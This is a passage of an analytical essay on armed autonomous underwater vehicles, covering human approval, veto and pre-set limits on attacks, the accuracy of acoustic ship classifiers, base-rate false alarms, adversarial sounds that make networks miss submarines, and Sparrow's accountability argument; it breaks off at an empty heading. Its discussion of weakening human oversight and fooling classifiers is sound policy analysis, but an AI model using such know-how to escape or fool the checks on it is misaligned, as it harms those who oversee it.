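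Better reports could help without requiring much more data. The twenty strongest tones in the contact's sound would fit into a single 60-byte message, with two bytes for each tone's frequency and one for its strength. The modems in the NATO-supported study can carry that much in a second. A trained analyst could compare those tones with the navy's records and disagree with the vehicle's label. The vehicle's software would still have selected which tones to send, so the analyst could not discover what it had missed. If the vehicle also had to send its second most likely label, the officer would at least know where to look for a mistake.

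An unexpected manoeuvre matters less when the vehicle needs permission to fire, so a learned pursuit policy weakens this form of control less than the others. The policy can still affect when the officer hears from the vehicle, especially if its designers rewarded it for staying hidden.

### Supervision with a veto

Under a veto, the vehicle announces that it is about to attack and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Supervisors of aircraft and ships can often watch a live picture and intervene whenever they see something wrong, but there is no live picture under water, so the supervisor depends on the announcement. The announcement reveals the vehicle just as a request for approval would, but it gives the navy less control over the attack.

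Lost messages affect a system that relies on vetoes differently from one that requires approval. Suppose one message in five fails in each direction, and a vehicle is about to make 100 mistaken attacks, all of which an attentive officer would stop. If the vehicle attacks unless vetoed, the officer learns of 80 attacks and 64 of the vetoes arrive, so 36 attacks go ahead. If the vehicle needs approval, none of them go ahead, but lost messages would block 36 out of 100 justified attacks at the first attempt.

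Sending everything three times would cut the 36 to fewer than two if the losses were independent. They often won't be, because the same noise or jammer can drown out all three copies. An enemy who jams the link also prevents attacks that need human approval, but if a human can only veto an attack, jamming blocks the veto and the attack goes ahead.

Learned behaviour makes a veto harder to use well. To intervene, supervisors must recognise that something has gone wrong, so they need to know roughly how the vehicle normally behaves. In the pool tests by Feng and colleagues, one robot stopped chasing the evader directly and moved to cut off its path. A supervisor who saw only two position reports could not tell whether a vehicle turning away from its target was moving to intercept it or had lost it and picked up another contact.

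A navy could reduce the risk from a vehicle that is out of contact by making its permission to attack expire. For example, the vehicle could be allowed to fire only within six hours of receiving a renewal from a shore station. It would have to come near enough to the surface to receive the renewal, but it would not have to transmit anything. If the war ended, the station would stop sending renewals, and attacks would stop once the last permission expired. American policy applies a related principle to semi-autonomous weapons, which may not pick new targets after losing contact. However, an enemy who destroyed the shore station would disarm every vehicle at sea within hours. This gives navies a reason to choose longer periods, but a permission that lasts three weeks gives people very little control.

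### Limits fixed before launch

If nobody can reach the vehicle, only the limits set in advance remain. Each has a gap that the others do not fully close.

| Limit | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The vehicle does not attack beyond a boundary | The vehicle may be wrong about its own position |
| Duration | The danger ends on a known date | The war, or the reason for the attack, may end sooner |
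| Target type | Whole categories, such as surface ships, are off limits | The software may put a contact in the wrong category |
| Number of shots | One fault can cause only so many losses | The first shot may be the mistaken one |
| Automatic shutdown | A vehicle that detects a fault disarms itself | Some faults go undetected |

The limit on target type can also become less reliable during a patrol. UNIDIR points out that a ship's acoustic signature changes as its parts wear or after a refit, and that the signature catalogue is harder to update when the vehicles carrying it are out of contact.

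The Swedish study *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022) describes two hypothetical missions that depend on such limits. In both, a small vehicle travels from a fictional country, Southland, to a harbour in Northland, with which Southland is in conflict. On the way are narrow straits, fishing grounds, a demilitarised zone and the waters of a neutral state. The mission lasts three weeks, without human contact. In the first version, the vehicle is unarmed, watches ships entering and leaving the harbour, and brings the information home. In the second, it is armed and attacks designated ships at the edge of Northland's territorial waters, then reports whether it succeeded.

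The two vehicles face nearly the same technical tasks, but the armed one may sink the wrong ship if it goes to the wrong harbour, while the same error by the unarmed one gives the navy useless information. The study concludes that controlling the unarmed vehicle is mainly a matter of completing the mission, since a small craft can do limited harm.

Tärnholm and Liwång distinguish the armed vehicle from a torpedo by its ability to select a target and act on its own conclusions. They add that the time between launch and attack could make its use more controversial. A torpedo cannot be recalled once fired either, but its crew have weighed the consequences shortly beforehand. If the vehicle attacks weeks after launch, the judgement made at launch may no longer hold, and it may be impossible to abort the mission. The report that the vehicle sends the navy afterwards comes too late for anyone to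 prevent the attack.

Limiting a vehicle to a small area may not give a commander tight control, because the commander also needs to know what passes through the area, and when. The imagined mission takes place at the mouth of a harbour, which is very small but full of ships that the vehicle must not attack. A patch of deep ocean a hundred times as large might contain none.

A learned policy makes it harder for a commander to judge possible attacks before launch. If the vehicle follows a fixed search pattern, the commander can work out that it will be in the northern corner on Tuesday and check whether a ferry crosses there that day. If a learned policy chooses the route, the commander has to assume that the vehicle could be anywhere inside the boundary at any time, and must therefore judge many more possible attacks. The boundary is no weaker, as long as separate software enforces it.

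One remedy is to tighten the limits on where and how long the vehicle patrols. If other traffic is evenly spread, a three-day patrol in a square 20 nautical miles on a side would have about one sixty-third as many chance meetings as a three-week patrol in a square 60 nautical miles on a side, because the area is one-ninth as large and the time one-seventh as long. But the navy would lose much of the endurance that made the vehicle attractive, so unpredictable behaviour directly reduces the vehicle's military usefulness.

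Predictability can also take the place of communication, because the more predictable a vehicle is, the more its owner knows without hearing from it. *Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) describes a scheme in which the vehicle and its control centre each predict what the other is doing and transmit only when something unexpected happens. A person sends high-level commands. Rahmati, Arjula and Pompili tested the scheme in a river, a lake and a coastal park in New Jersey. A vehicle whose policy often surprises its owner would have to transmit more or leave the owner knowing less.

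A navy could try to recover some of this knowledge by running a copy of the policy on shore. The copy would predict the vehicle's movements only if it received the same observations, which the link cannot carry. A diffusion-based policy like that of Guo and colleagues also starts from random noise, so two copies could choose different paths from identical observations unless the engineers gave them the same noise.

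Limits can in turn disturb the policy. When a boundary rule turns a vehicle back during a chase, the vehicle may face a situation that its training never included, and its partners may be relying on it to block an escape route. Designers could train the team with the boundaries in place, but they would still want the final check on firing to be outside the policy, so that the team could not fire even if it moved erratically.

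### Does an empty vehicle have to wait?

Sparrow and Lucas argue that the legal duty to take feasible precautions supports requiring human approval, because a vehicle can wait for an answer without putting a crew in danger. They also consider what its supporters call supervised autonomy, in which the vehicle consults a person only when the risk of hitting an illegitimate target passes a set threshold. This would require fewer messages, but it relies on software being able to estimate the risk of a mistake more easily than it can identify the target, and Sparrow and Lucas doubt that this is always so. If the software labelled a neutral submarine as hostile with high confidence, the estimated risk would stay below the threshold and the vehicle would attack without requesting approval.

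Militaries reply that asking for permission may expose the vehicle to destruction, which makes waiting hardly feasible, and that friendly forces may be relying on the vehicle. Sailors may also have to take over the work it was meant to spare them. Sparrow and Lucas expect human supervision to work against opponents with little technology, who cannot disrupt the communications link, but to become unattractive against stronger opponents.

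This is a good reply when delay would lead to deaths. A vehicle guarding a convoy may have only a few minutes to act when it detects a submarine moving into a firing position, and the convoy's crews would suffer if it did nothing. On most patrols, though, if the vehicle waits and the submarine slips away, the navy has only lost an opportunity, which is a normal consequence of taking care.

The vehicle's price also matters. Furgolle puts a military-grade glider at around 250,000 euros and describes a debate among navies about which craft they can treat as expendable. A navy that treats a vehicle as expendable can't easily argue that the risk of losing it makes a precaution unfeasible. The argument is stronger for an extra-large vehicle, since a navy may own only a handful.

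Sparrow and Lucas observe that supporters of uncrewed weapons often recommend them because an uncrewed craft can take more precautions before it attacks. That advantage disappears if the owners program the craft to protect itself first. A navy could reasonably let the craft fire without asking permission in some emergencies, but it should name those emergencies in advance instead of treating every patrol as one.

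### When the link is too poor

Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the required level of human control with the weapon's task and surroundings, and would require higher levels for weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms. By that standard, a team of trained vehicles on a long patrol needs human approval for each attack, even though approval is hardest to obtain there. The vehicles would have to stay within communication range of a ship, surface to request approval, or let the target go.

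The Geneva rolling text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A navy could read poor communication as part of the "context" and conclude that less control is appropriate. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, however, the features that make a weapon harder to control are grounds for demanding more control. Their reading is better because otherwise a navy could reduce its obligations simply by sending the weapon somewhere more remote.

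Albrecht and colleagues doubt that meaningful human control is workable in some maritime uses. They argue that it requires a person who is significantly involved in the decision and has the expertise to judge it. Weak underwater communication links make that involvement difficult. Meaningful control also conflicts with the purpose of highly autonomous systems, which people build to remove the human operator. They think that adding a person will either slow the machine down or leave the person approving its decisions without judging them. They accept that human control is the only known remedy for gaps in responsibility. They conclude that highly autonomous systems are unjustifiable where these gaps matter most, and that developers should build systems that support human decisions instead.

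That conclusion fits the three-week patrol well, but it is too sweeping for a vehicle working 15 kilometres from a ship, where a question and answer take 20 seconds and the officer could receive a modest amount of evidence. Albrecht and colleagues treat underwater communication as a single barrier and give no figures for range or delay. Such figures suggest that communication worsens gradually, so a rule could allow armed vehicles where it is best and forbid them where it is worse.

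UNIDIR notes that poor communication is one of the oldest problems of war at sea and that navies have always had to give distant commanders great freedom. This tradition supports leaving the decision to fire to a captain who is out of contact with headquarters but can look at the evidence on the spot. Defenders of long patrols can appeal to it, but an uncrewed vehicle has no one aboard to make that decision.

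Another proposal would replace human control with certification. The navy would test the vehicle until the results showed that mistaken attacks were rare enough, then let it operate alone. A version of this idea appears in the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI, which Albrecht and colleagues quote: the less oversight people can exercise, "the more extensive testing and stricter governance is required". Albrecht and colleagues accept that reasoning for self-driving cars, where they find it hard to name a further objection once a system is demonstrably safe, but they do not extend it to weapons. French rules already require safety inspections and trained operators for civilian maritime drones, according to Furgolle, but checking that a craft won't endanger shipping reveals little about whom it would attack.

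To be 95% confident that a vehicle makes fewer than one mistaken attack in 1,000 decisions, a navy would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake. Omeke and colleagues put the cost of a research vessel at $20,000 to $50,000 a day. At one trial a day, the ship time would cost between $60 million and $150 million, less than the cost overrun on the US Navy's Orca programme. A rich navy could afford that, but the trials would take more than eight years unless it used several ships.

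Making the trials realistic would be harder. Dol and colleagues measured how sound travelled in the Oslofjord in the spring of 2019 and chose the same season for their 2022 demonstration, hoping for similar conditions. The water had changed so much that they could not compare their simulations with the results. A software fault that had not shown up in simulations or two rounds of harbour tests appeared at sea, when several devices tried to join the network at once. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) says that meaningful test data remain so hard to gather that only a few privileged groups can do research on underwater acoustic communication. A weapon would need to perform well in many seas, against an enemy trying to deceive it.

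Tärnholm and Liwång suggest a more gradual approach, using unarmed vehicles in real operations first to learn how reliable they are. They think discussion of armed vehicles gives too much weight to extreme but unlikely outcomes. They don't estimate how unlikely these outcomes are, and finding out is the best reason to follow their advice. An unarmed vehicle could record each contact it would have attacked, and analysts could check the list after it returned. Over several years, this would produce far more evidence than a test range, at little risk to anyone. However, peacetime patrols would not show how the software copes with wartime decoys.

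The results would apply only to the software the navy had tested. If engineers retrained the policy after each patrol, or let it keep learning at sea as Ma and colleagues envisage, the earlier trials would provide little evidence of how the new version would behave. A navy that relied on certification would have to freeze the policy before launch and repeat at least part of the testing after every change.

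## How reliably can learned vehicles identify a lawful target?

How often the vehicle labels a contact correctly matters a great deal, whether an officer approves each attack or a navy relies on tests before launch. There are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes at sea than elsewhere. Sparrow and Lucas point out that a naval battle involves fewer potential targets than a land battle. Sonar and radar also distinguish military from civilian vessels better than cameras and laser sensors distinguish targets on land. Few civilian submarines are close to military ones in size or sound, and those mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables. A submarine also can't disguise itself as easily as a fighter who changes into civilian clothes, because it can't leave behind the machinery and propeller that help identify it.

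This argument works well for telling a military submarine from a civilian one, but less well for telling whether the submarine belongs to the enemy. It also depends on the contact being a submarine, and contacts in past submarine hunts were often something else.

### The four hard cases under water

Sparrow and Lucas name four kinds of target that would make distinction difficult for an autonomous weapon at sea: neutral warships, ships that have surrendered, ships too badly damaged to fight, and merchant ships. Their examples are mostly surface ships, and the difficulties change when the target is submerged.

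Nationality is harder to establish, because a submerged submarine shows no flag or hull number and its class may not reveal its owner. Russia, for example, has sold Kilo-class submarines to China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam. Sparrow and Lucas expect that a weapon would sometimes have to judge a warship by its past activity and how threatening its current behavior is, and they leave open whether computers will ever be able to do this. A programmer could avoid the problem by letting the weapon attack only vessels that are firing, but that would make it much less useful for strikes or for closing off an area. A vehicle hunting an enemy submarine would have to wait until the submarine had launched a torpedo.

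Location can partly make up for the missing flag, since a navy knows where its own submarines are and can ask its allies about theirs. But a neutral state has no reason to share the positions of its submarines.

Submarine crews seldom surrender underwater, because they have to surface to show that they are surrendering. But when a submarine starts to rise, a vehicle following it cannot determine whether the crew is surrendering, getting air to run the diesel engines or preparing to attack.

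Damage is also hard to recognise. People can sometimes see that a listing ship can no longer fight, but they cannot see a submarine that has lost power and settled on the seabed. The submarine makes little noise, so a vehicle that only listens would probably miss it, which protects the crew. On active sonar, however, it would look much like a submarine hiding on the bottom.

Merchant ships don't travel under water, so a weapon restricted to submarines can be used without assessing a merchant ship's cargo. It could still attack a merchant ship, though, if its software mistook the ship for a submarine. A navy can guard against this without a classifier by setting the torpedo never to rise above a certain depth, but then the torpedo couldn't hit a submarine near the surface either.

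### How software recognises a vessel by its sound

An underwater microphone records changes in pressure. Software cuts the recording into clips, often five seconds long, and turns each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Rotating machinery makes steady tones, which appear as lines. A five-bladed propeller that turns twice a second beats the water ten times a second, so an analyst would look for a rhythm at 10 hertz and its multiples.

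Sonar operators have long used two kinds of analysis to bring out these features. LOFAR removes the broad background noise and keeps the tones, while DEMON measures how the propeller makes the noise rise and fall. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026), in *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, fed both to neural networks along with two general-purpose kinds of spectrogram. A network learns which patterns go with which type of ship from clips that people have labelled, then gives each new clip a probability for every type in its training data.

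A vessel's acoustic signature is not fixed. Tyagi (2026) explains in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* that a vessel's motion towards or away from the listener shifts its tones, and that faint tones take longer to detect. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) found that sounds vary widely within a type of ship and resemble those of other types, and suggested sorting ships by the number of propeller blades, size and engine instead. Types such as "cargo ship" are defined by purpose, which affects a vessel's sound only indirectly, and whether a vessel is hostile need not affect its sound at all.

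### New ships and new waters

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, adapted a network trained on 300,000 hours of human speech and classified ships with over 99% accuracy on the two standard collections of ship recordings, DeepShip and ShipsEar. DeepShip covers 265 vessels of four types, recorded off western Canada, and ShipsEar covers 11 types of vessel recorded off the Atlantic coast of Spain. The researchers held back a tenth of the five-second clips for the final test, but they describe no step to keep clips of the same ship from appearing in both the training and test data. Without that step, a network can score well partly by recognising ships it was trained on.

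In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether the same ships appear in both training and test. They compared the random split that most researchers use with one that had no ships in common, both on existing collections and on their own. Hu and colleagues ran a harder test by training on DeepShip's Canadian recordings and testing on ShipsEar's Spanish ones, which had different waters, equipment and ships.

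| Test | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues, DeepShip | Ships new to the network | 71% | 59% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, VTUAD (Canadian recordings in one-second clips) | Ships new to the network | 89% | 42% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, UniqueShip | Ships new to the network | 83% | 67% |
| Hu and colleagues, plain network | Canada to Spain | 69% | 47% |
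| Huang and colleagues, ordinary networks | Canada to Spain, passenger ships only | 92–96% | 53–70% |
| Huang and colleagues, speech network | Canada to Spain, passenger ships only | 99% | 97% |

The speech network is the exception, and it may be a real advance. It correctly identified 29 of 30 full recordings, but only 80% of the five-second clips. All 30 recordings were of passenger ships, so a program that always answered "passenger ship" would have scored 100%. The test therefore could not measure how often the network mistakes other vessels for passenger ships. That error rate matters most for a weapon, because it corresponds to how often the software would mistake a harmless contact for an enemy submarine.

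Hu and colleagues raised the accuracy on Spanish recordings to 75% with a system that combines many networks and adjusts itself to the incoming sound. Several existing methods of adjustment assume that each batch of clips mixes different types of ship, but a passing ship fills a whole batch. When clips arrived in that realistic order, the accuracy of these methods fell from about 72% to 42%, well below that of the plain network without adjustment.

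Noise also has a large effect on accuracy. *Path-Routing Convolution and Scalable Lightweight Networks for Robust Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* reports that a design for small sensors was 98.58% accurate, but only 77.8% accurate at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, where the ship's sound is still ten times as powerful as the noise. The sound of a quiet, distant submarine may be fainter than the noise of the sea around it.

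More recordings would improve results only slowly. Hashemi and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of ships added about 2.5 percentage points, and each doubling of the recording time added about one. If the trend for ships continued, getting from 67% to 99% would take 13 doublings, or about 26 million ships, far more than the world's merchant fleet. Any large improvement will have to come mainly from better methods or sensors.

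### Vessels the software has never heard

An ordinary classifier has to choose among the labels it was trained on, so it gives a familiar label even to something new. A safer system could answer "unknown". Hu and colleagues trained systems on three types of ship, then tested them with added clips of a fourth type and of background noise. A plain network with a standard check rejected only 18% of the unfamiliar clips. Their own system rejected 61%, but also 32% of the clips it should have accepted. On the Spanish recordings it rejected 58% of the unfamiliar clips and 27% of those it should have accepted, so even the best system accepted about four in ten unfamiliar clips as familiar.

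Some of the system's apparent caution was a response to unfamiliar individual ships. It rejected 30% of clips from vessels in its training data and 45% of clips from other vessels of the same types. Across all clips, including rejected ones, its top-ranked type was correct for about 88% of clips from the known vessels and 65% from the new ones. A neutral navy's new submarine would be unfamiliar both as a type and as an individual vessel, and these results give little assurance that the software would reject it.

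A navy that could recognise an individual submarine would also know which country it belonged to. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *ONCship*, trained networks to name particular ships and tested them on separate encounters with those ships. The correct ship was ranked first just over 53% of the time and in the top five nearly 69% of the time. Tyagi set a stricter test, in which a network compared new recordings of 40 ships it had not trained on with stored recordings of earlier passages. The top match was right 25% of the time, compared with 26% for an automated comparison of tones. Tyagi concludes that such software can give an analyst a shortlist but cannot identify a ship by itself.

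### The missing submarines

These experiments all concern surface vessels because the public recordings are of surface vessels. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) lists the vessel types in ShipsEar, which include mussel boats, dredgers and sailing boats but no warships or submarines. Some types are rare. One test contains only six clips of pilot boats, so a single mistake changes the accuracy for that type by 17 percentage points.

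The newer collections are far larger, but they share a limit in how recordings are labelled. Cao and colleagues assembled 4,521 hours of sound and labelled much of it using AIS, the radio broadcasts in which ships report their identity, type and position. A submerged submarine doesn't broadcast, so this method cannot label one, however many hours are recorded. The collections also cover a narrow range of places. Four of the seven that Cao and colleagues compare, including the two largest, come from the same Canadian observatory.

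Navies keep their recordings of submarines secret. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives confidentiality as the main reason public sonar images are also scarce. Outside researchers therefore have to find substitutes. *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), for example, compared 14 networks using simulated submarine sounds and real recordings of other craft.

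A navy's own classifier may be much better than any public one, since it can train on data that universities never see, but the public figures don't show whether it is. A navy will have many recordings of its own submarines, fewer of its rivals', and very few of a rival's submarines in war, when the crew may have shut down machinery that runs in peacetime. In the published tests, accuracy falls when conditions are unfamiliar, so a navy's classifier is also likely to become less accurate when the weapon is in use.

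### Deliberate deception

In the tests so far, nobody was trying to mislead the software, as an enemy would. Submarines release decoys that imitate their sound, and weapons designers have begun to use machine learning against these decoys. Chinese engineers built a classifier for very fast torpedoes that distinguished real targets from decoys with an average accuracy of 92.2%, according to NextGen Defense. Combat data were scarce, so the engineers simulated decoys from physical models and test-range data and used a second network to refine them, according to The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025). The result is therefore a better guide to the classifier's accuracy against decoys like the simulated ones than against a decoy that an enemy has designed to beat it.

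The deception can also be subtle. In *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024), Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin at the US Naval Postgraduate School simulated a submarine accompanied by a separate sound source and calculated what that source should play to make a neural network miss the submarine. The sounds worked against a variety of networks and barely changed the spectrogram. The calculation uses the network's inner workings, which an enemy would not normally have but might get by recovering a lost vehicle, and navies expect to lose the cheaper vehicles.

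The same mathematics could in principle also make a harmless vessel register as a submarine. A belligerent might gain if this led its opponent to sink a neutral ship. Omeke and colleagues warn that defences developed on land often fail under water, because realistic examples of attacks are hard to produce for training and natural changes in the sea hide the statistical traces of tampering. They add that whales and dolphins can also cause errors, since software may classify their calls as mechanical sounds.

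### False contacts in past hunts

Human crews have made the same mistake. On 1 May 1982, during the Falklands War, the Argentine submarine San Luis attacked two British frigates. The National Interest's *How the Falklands War (Thanks to a Stealthy Submarine) Could Have Gone* recounts that the frigates and their helicopters responded with thirty depth charges and many torpedoes, and killed several whales. After the Argentine surface fleet withdrew, only the San Luis was left to oppose the British force, but British crews reported sonar contacts and periscopes everywhere and fired nine torpedoes in waters the submarine never approached. On 8 May, the San Luis's crew believed that a British submarine had fired at them.

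The British crews had good reason to fire at doubtful contacts. A submarine they missed could have sunk their ship and killed hundreds of people, while a wasted torpedo cost money. A designer who sets the threshold at which a classifier raises an alarm faces the same choice, and a navy at war will press for a low threshold. In the Falklands, the errors mainly harmed whales, but the harm could have been much worse if a neutral submarine had been nearby.

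Another difficulty is that experts may be unable to establish which past contacts were real, even after years of study. This happened with Sweden's hunts for foreign submarines in the 1980s and early 1990s. *Applying Data Mining and Machine Learning Techniques to Submarine Intelligence Analysis* (1997) describes more than 6,000 reports, most of them sightings by people and most of those by civilians. The military sorted the reports by quality, with a top category for activity it regarded as confirmed. In 1995 a government commission agreed that there had been credible observations of foreign submarines but said it was impossible to state how many, and it did not accept the military's categories as a way to decide which reports were credible.

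### Why most alarms could be wrong

In a submarine hunt, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms, because few of the things it hears are submarines. Suppose one contact in 1,000 is an enemy submarine, and the classifier catches 99% of submarines but raises a false alarm for 1% of everything else. It would then raise about ten false alarms for every submarine it caught. These figures are hypothetical, and more favorable than most published results.

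Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 contacts are enemy submarines. The classifier flags 99 of them, along with 1% of the other 99,900 contacts, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. An officer who heard that the software was "99% accurate" and approved every attack would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

Using several vehicles can make alarms more reliable, but only if the vehicles don't all make the same errors. Suppose three vehicles judge every contact, and the team raises an alarm only when at least two judge it to be a target. If their errors are independent, two vehicles will rarely make the same mistake about the same contact, and about 77% of alarms are right. If all three run the same network and make the same errors, the second and third votes add nothing, and 9% of alarms are right, as with a single vehicle.

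| Who decides | Submarines flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | 99 of 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Three vehicles, independent errors | About 100 of 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Three vehicles, a tenth of false alarms shared by all | About 100 of 100 | 124 | 45% |
| Three vehicles, identical errors | 99 of 100 | 999 | 9% |

The third row shows that the benefit is easily lost. Even if all three vehicles share just one false alarm in ten, fewer than half of the team's alarms are correct.

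Vehicles in a real team will probably share many errors. Hashemi and colleagues trained a second program to predict which clips their classifier would get wrong, using facts such as a ship's size, speed and distance. The individual ship's characteristics predicted mistakes far better than its distance from the microphone. Their recordings all came from within 2 kilometres, but the finding suggests that if one vehicle misclassifies a ship, others listening from different places would tend to misclassify it too. Listening for longer may not help much either, since the ship would remain hard to classify. If vehicles also share their conclusions over a link, one that adopts a partner's label adds no independent evidence.

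Engineers can make the votes more independent by using different methods or different sensors. In Tyagi's results, the network and the comparison of tones each chose the right ship about a quarter of the time, but they often failed on different ships, and combining their scores raised the figure to 35%. A navy could likewise pair passive sonar with a sensor that detects a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field. This costs more than three copies of the same software, and magnetic sensors work only at short range.

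The other remedy is to change where the vehicle listens. If intelligence or a narrow strait raised the share of contacts that are enemy submarines to one in ten, 92% of a single vehicle's alarms would be right with the same classifier. Tight limits on area and time therefore improve identification as well as control. Because the share of enemy submarines varies by place, a commander cannot use an error rate measured in one place to judge how far to trust an alarm in another.

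Mistakes under water will often waste a weapon without killing a civilian, which supports much of the optimistic case. Many false alarms would come from whales, rocks or wrecks, and a torpedo that stayed deep would not hit a surface ship. The important exception is other navies' submarines, because they most resemble the target and a depth limit does not protect them.

### Pursuit does not correct a wrong label

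Feng and colleagues reached a 97% capture rate in one simulation. If a team with that rate chased 100 of the single vehicle's alarms from the invented example, it would catch about 97 contacts, and about 88 of them would be the wrong object.

Better pursuit can make a vehicle's identification of a target seem more reliable than it is. A submarine crew that discovers several vehicles closing in will probably turn away, speed up or go quiet, whichever navy it belongs to. If the software or a distant officer treats evasion as a sign of hostile intent, the chase produces the evidence used to justify the attack. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a weapon might judge a target partly by its threatening behaviour. This has the same problem, because a neutral captain has good reason to act defensively when strange vehicles surround the boat.

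The vehicle receives a stronger signal as it gets closer, so a sensible design would have it classify the contact again before firing. This can correct an error caused by noise, but it will not help if the network has learned to misidentify that kind of vessel.

### What testing can show

Engineers can test much of a classifier on shore, which makes it cheaper to examine than a whole vehicle. They can replay thousands of hours of recorded ordinary traffic and count the false alarms. They can also play the same recordings to every network in a team and measure how often the errors coincide. This matters as much as each network's error rate, but none of the pursuit studies measured it. The tests have to use ships that are new to the software and play their sounds in the original order, or the results will overstate its accuracy, as Hashemi's and Hu's experiments show.

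Very low error rates are still hard to demonstrate. If one contact in 1,000 is a submarine, a classifier must raise a false alarm for no more than about one harmless contact in 100,000 for 99% of its alarms to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a navy would need to test the classifier on about 300,000 independent harmless contacts without a single false alarm. UniqueShip has recordings of 4,218 vessels. A perfect score would show only that the false-alarm rate was probably below one in 1,400, and more clips of the same ships would add little.

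Tests cannot cover a submarine that nobody has recorded or a decoy that an enemy has not yet revealed. Testers can hold some types back from training and see whether the software rejects them, as Hu and colleagues did, but this only measures its response to the unknowns they chose.

Tärnholm and Liwång's proposal to send unarmed vehicles on patrol first would fill some of these gaps, but the Swedish commission's experience suggests that nobody may ever learn what many of the contacts were. If analysts leave those contacts out of the count, the error rate will look lower than it is. A navy could report them separately and plant known targets among the unknown ones, including allied submarines whose movements it knows.

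Retraining can also make identification less reliable, because a network that has just learned one new sound may have become worse at recognising others. The five-minute updates that Peck reported for the sonar program SensorMAX are useful when a crew checks the output. In a weapon that fires by itself, no crew would catch the errors, and five minutes is too short to test for them at sea. Automatically replaying the old test recordings could catch some of these losses before the update goes out. Systems that keep adjusting on board, like the one Hu and colleagues built, would need a similar check inside the vehicle.

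### Is matching human performance enough?

Defenders of autonomous weapons often say that a machine need only do as well as the people it replaces. Sparrow and Lucas raise, but do not endorse, the objection that morality "demands perfection" in the duty to avoid unnecessary killing, even though people often fail in it. On this view, there is something troubling about justifying a weapon because it makes no more mistakes than a person would.

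Requiring perfection before a weapon can be used would rule out crewed submarines and frigates as well. The law requires feasible care, and a captain who takes that care and is still mistaken has not committed a crime. The objection is more persuasive as a warning against complacency. Even with a low error rate, a navy must prevent the errors it can, and a good average does not show that feasible care was taken when the vehicle could have waited, listened again or asked an officer.

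Comparing the machine with people is also difficult. Tyagi compares two automated methods and makes no claim about how either would perform against a human analyst. The Falklands episodes show that crews fire at false contacts, but the rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many doubtful contacts the crews left alone. The result would also depend on which people the machine has to match. A sonar team aboard a submarine has the full recording and can manoeuvre for a better one, while an officer on shore may have only a short report. If a navy chose the officer as its standard, it would be comparing the machine with someone who had less information because of the machine's own poor communications.

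Even a fair comparison of average error rates would leave out whether the errors happen together. Suppose a neutral navy sends a new class of submarine to sea, and 50 crews each have a 2% chance of mistaking it for an enemy. On average, one crew attacks it. If 50 vehicles instead share a single network with a 2% chance of having learned the wrong label for that class, the average is the same, but there is a 98% chance that no vehicle attacks and a 2% chance that all 50 are ready to. After a first mistaken attack, a navy could warn its crews by radio. Vehicles on a silent patrol might not receive the warning for weeks, so their tolerable error rate would have to be lower than that of the crews they replace.

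## Who is accountable when an underwater vehicle attacks wrongly?

Suppose three vehicles on a silent patrol share a classifier that mislabels a neutral navy's new class of submarine as hostile. They close in on the first boat of that class, and one vehicle fires, sinking the submarine with 40 people on board. Philosophers have argued for nearly two decades over whether anyone would deserve the blame for an attack like this.

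### Sparrow's argument that nobody is to blame

The best-known argument that nobody would be accountable comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow mentions MANTA, an underwater vehicle that the US Navy was then researching to hunt and destroy submarines on its own, but his main example is an uncrewed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The aircraft's software decides to attack for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners, not because of a malfunction. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

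Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because nobody can prosecute a war crime without an accused. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

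He first considers the programmers. They are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer has accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also come to do things its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

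Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thinks this may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it is unfair if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander would be answering for decisions that somebody or something else made.

The only remaining candidate is the machine itself, which could be held responsible only if people could punish it. Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. Sparrow doubts that such machines will ever exist. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders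 do not fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment.

How the argument applies to underwater vehicles depends heavily on what counts as choosing. Neither a learned pursuit policy nor a classifier has purposes of its own in Sparrow's sense, and the three vehicles sank the neutral submarine by mistake, whereas the aircraft in his example bombed the soldiers deliberately. By his reasoning, the vehicles are closer to artillery, and the officer who launched them can be responsible. But an artillery officer knows roughly how widely the shells scatter, while the officer who launched the vehicles may not have known how the classifier would label a submarine whose sound was not in its training data. With present technology, then, the officer's responsibility depends mainly on what the officer could have known.

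### Is launching the weapon the fault?

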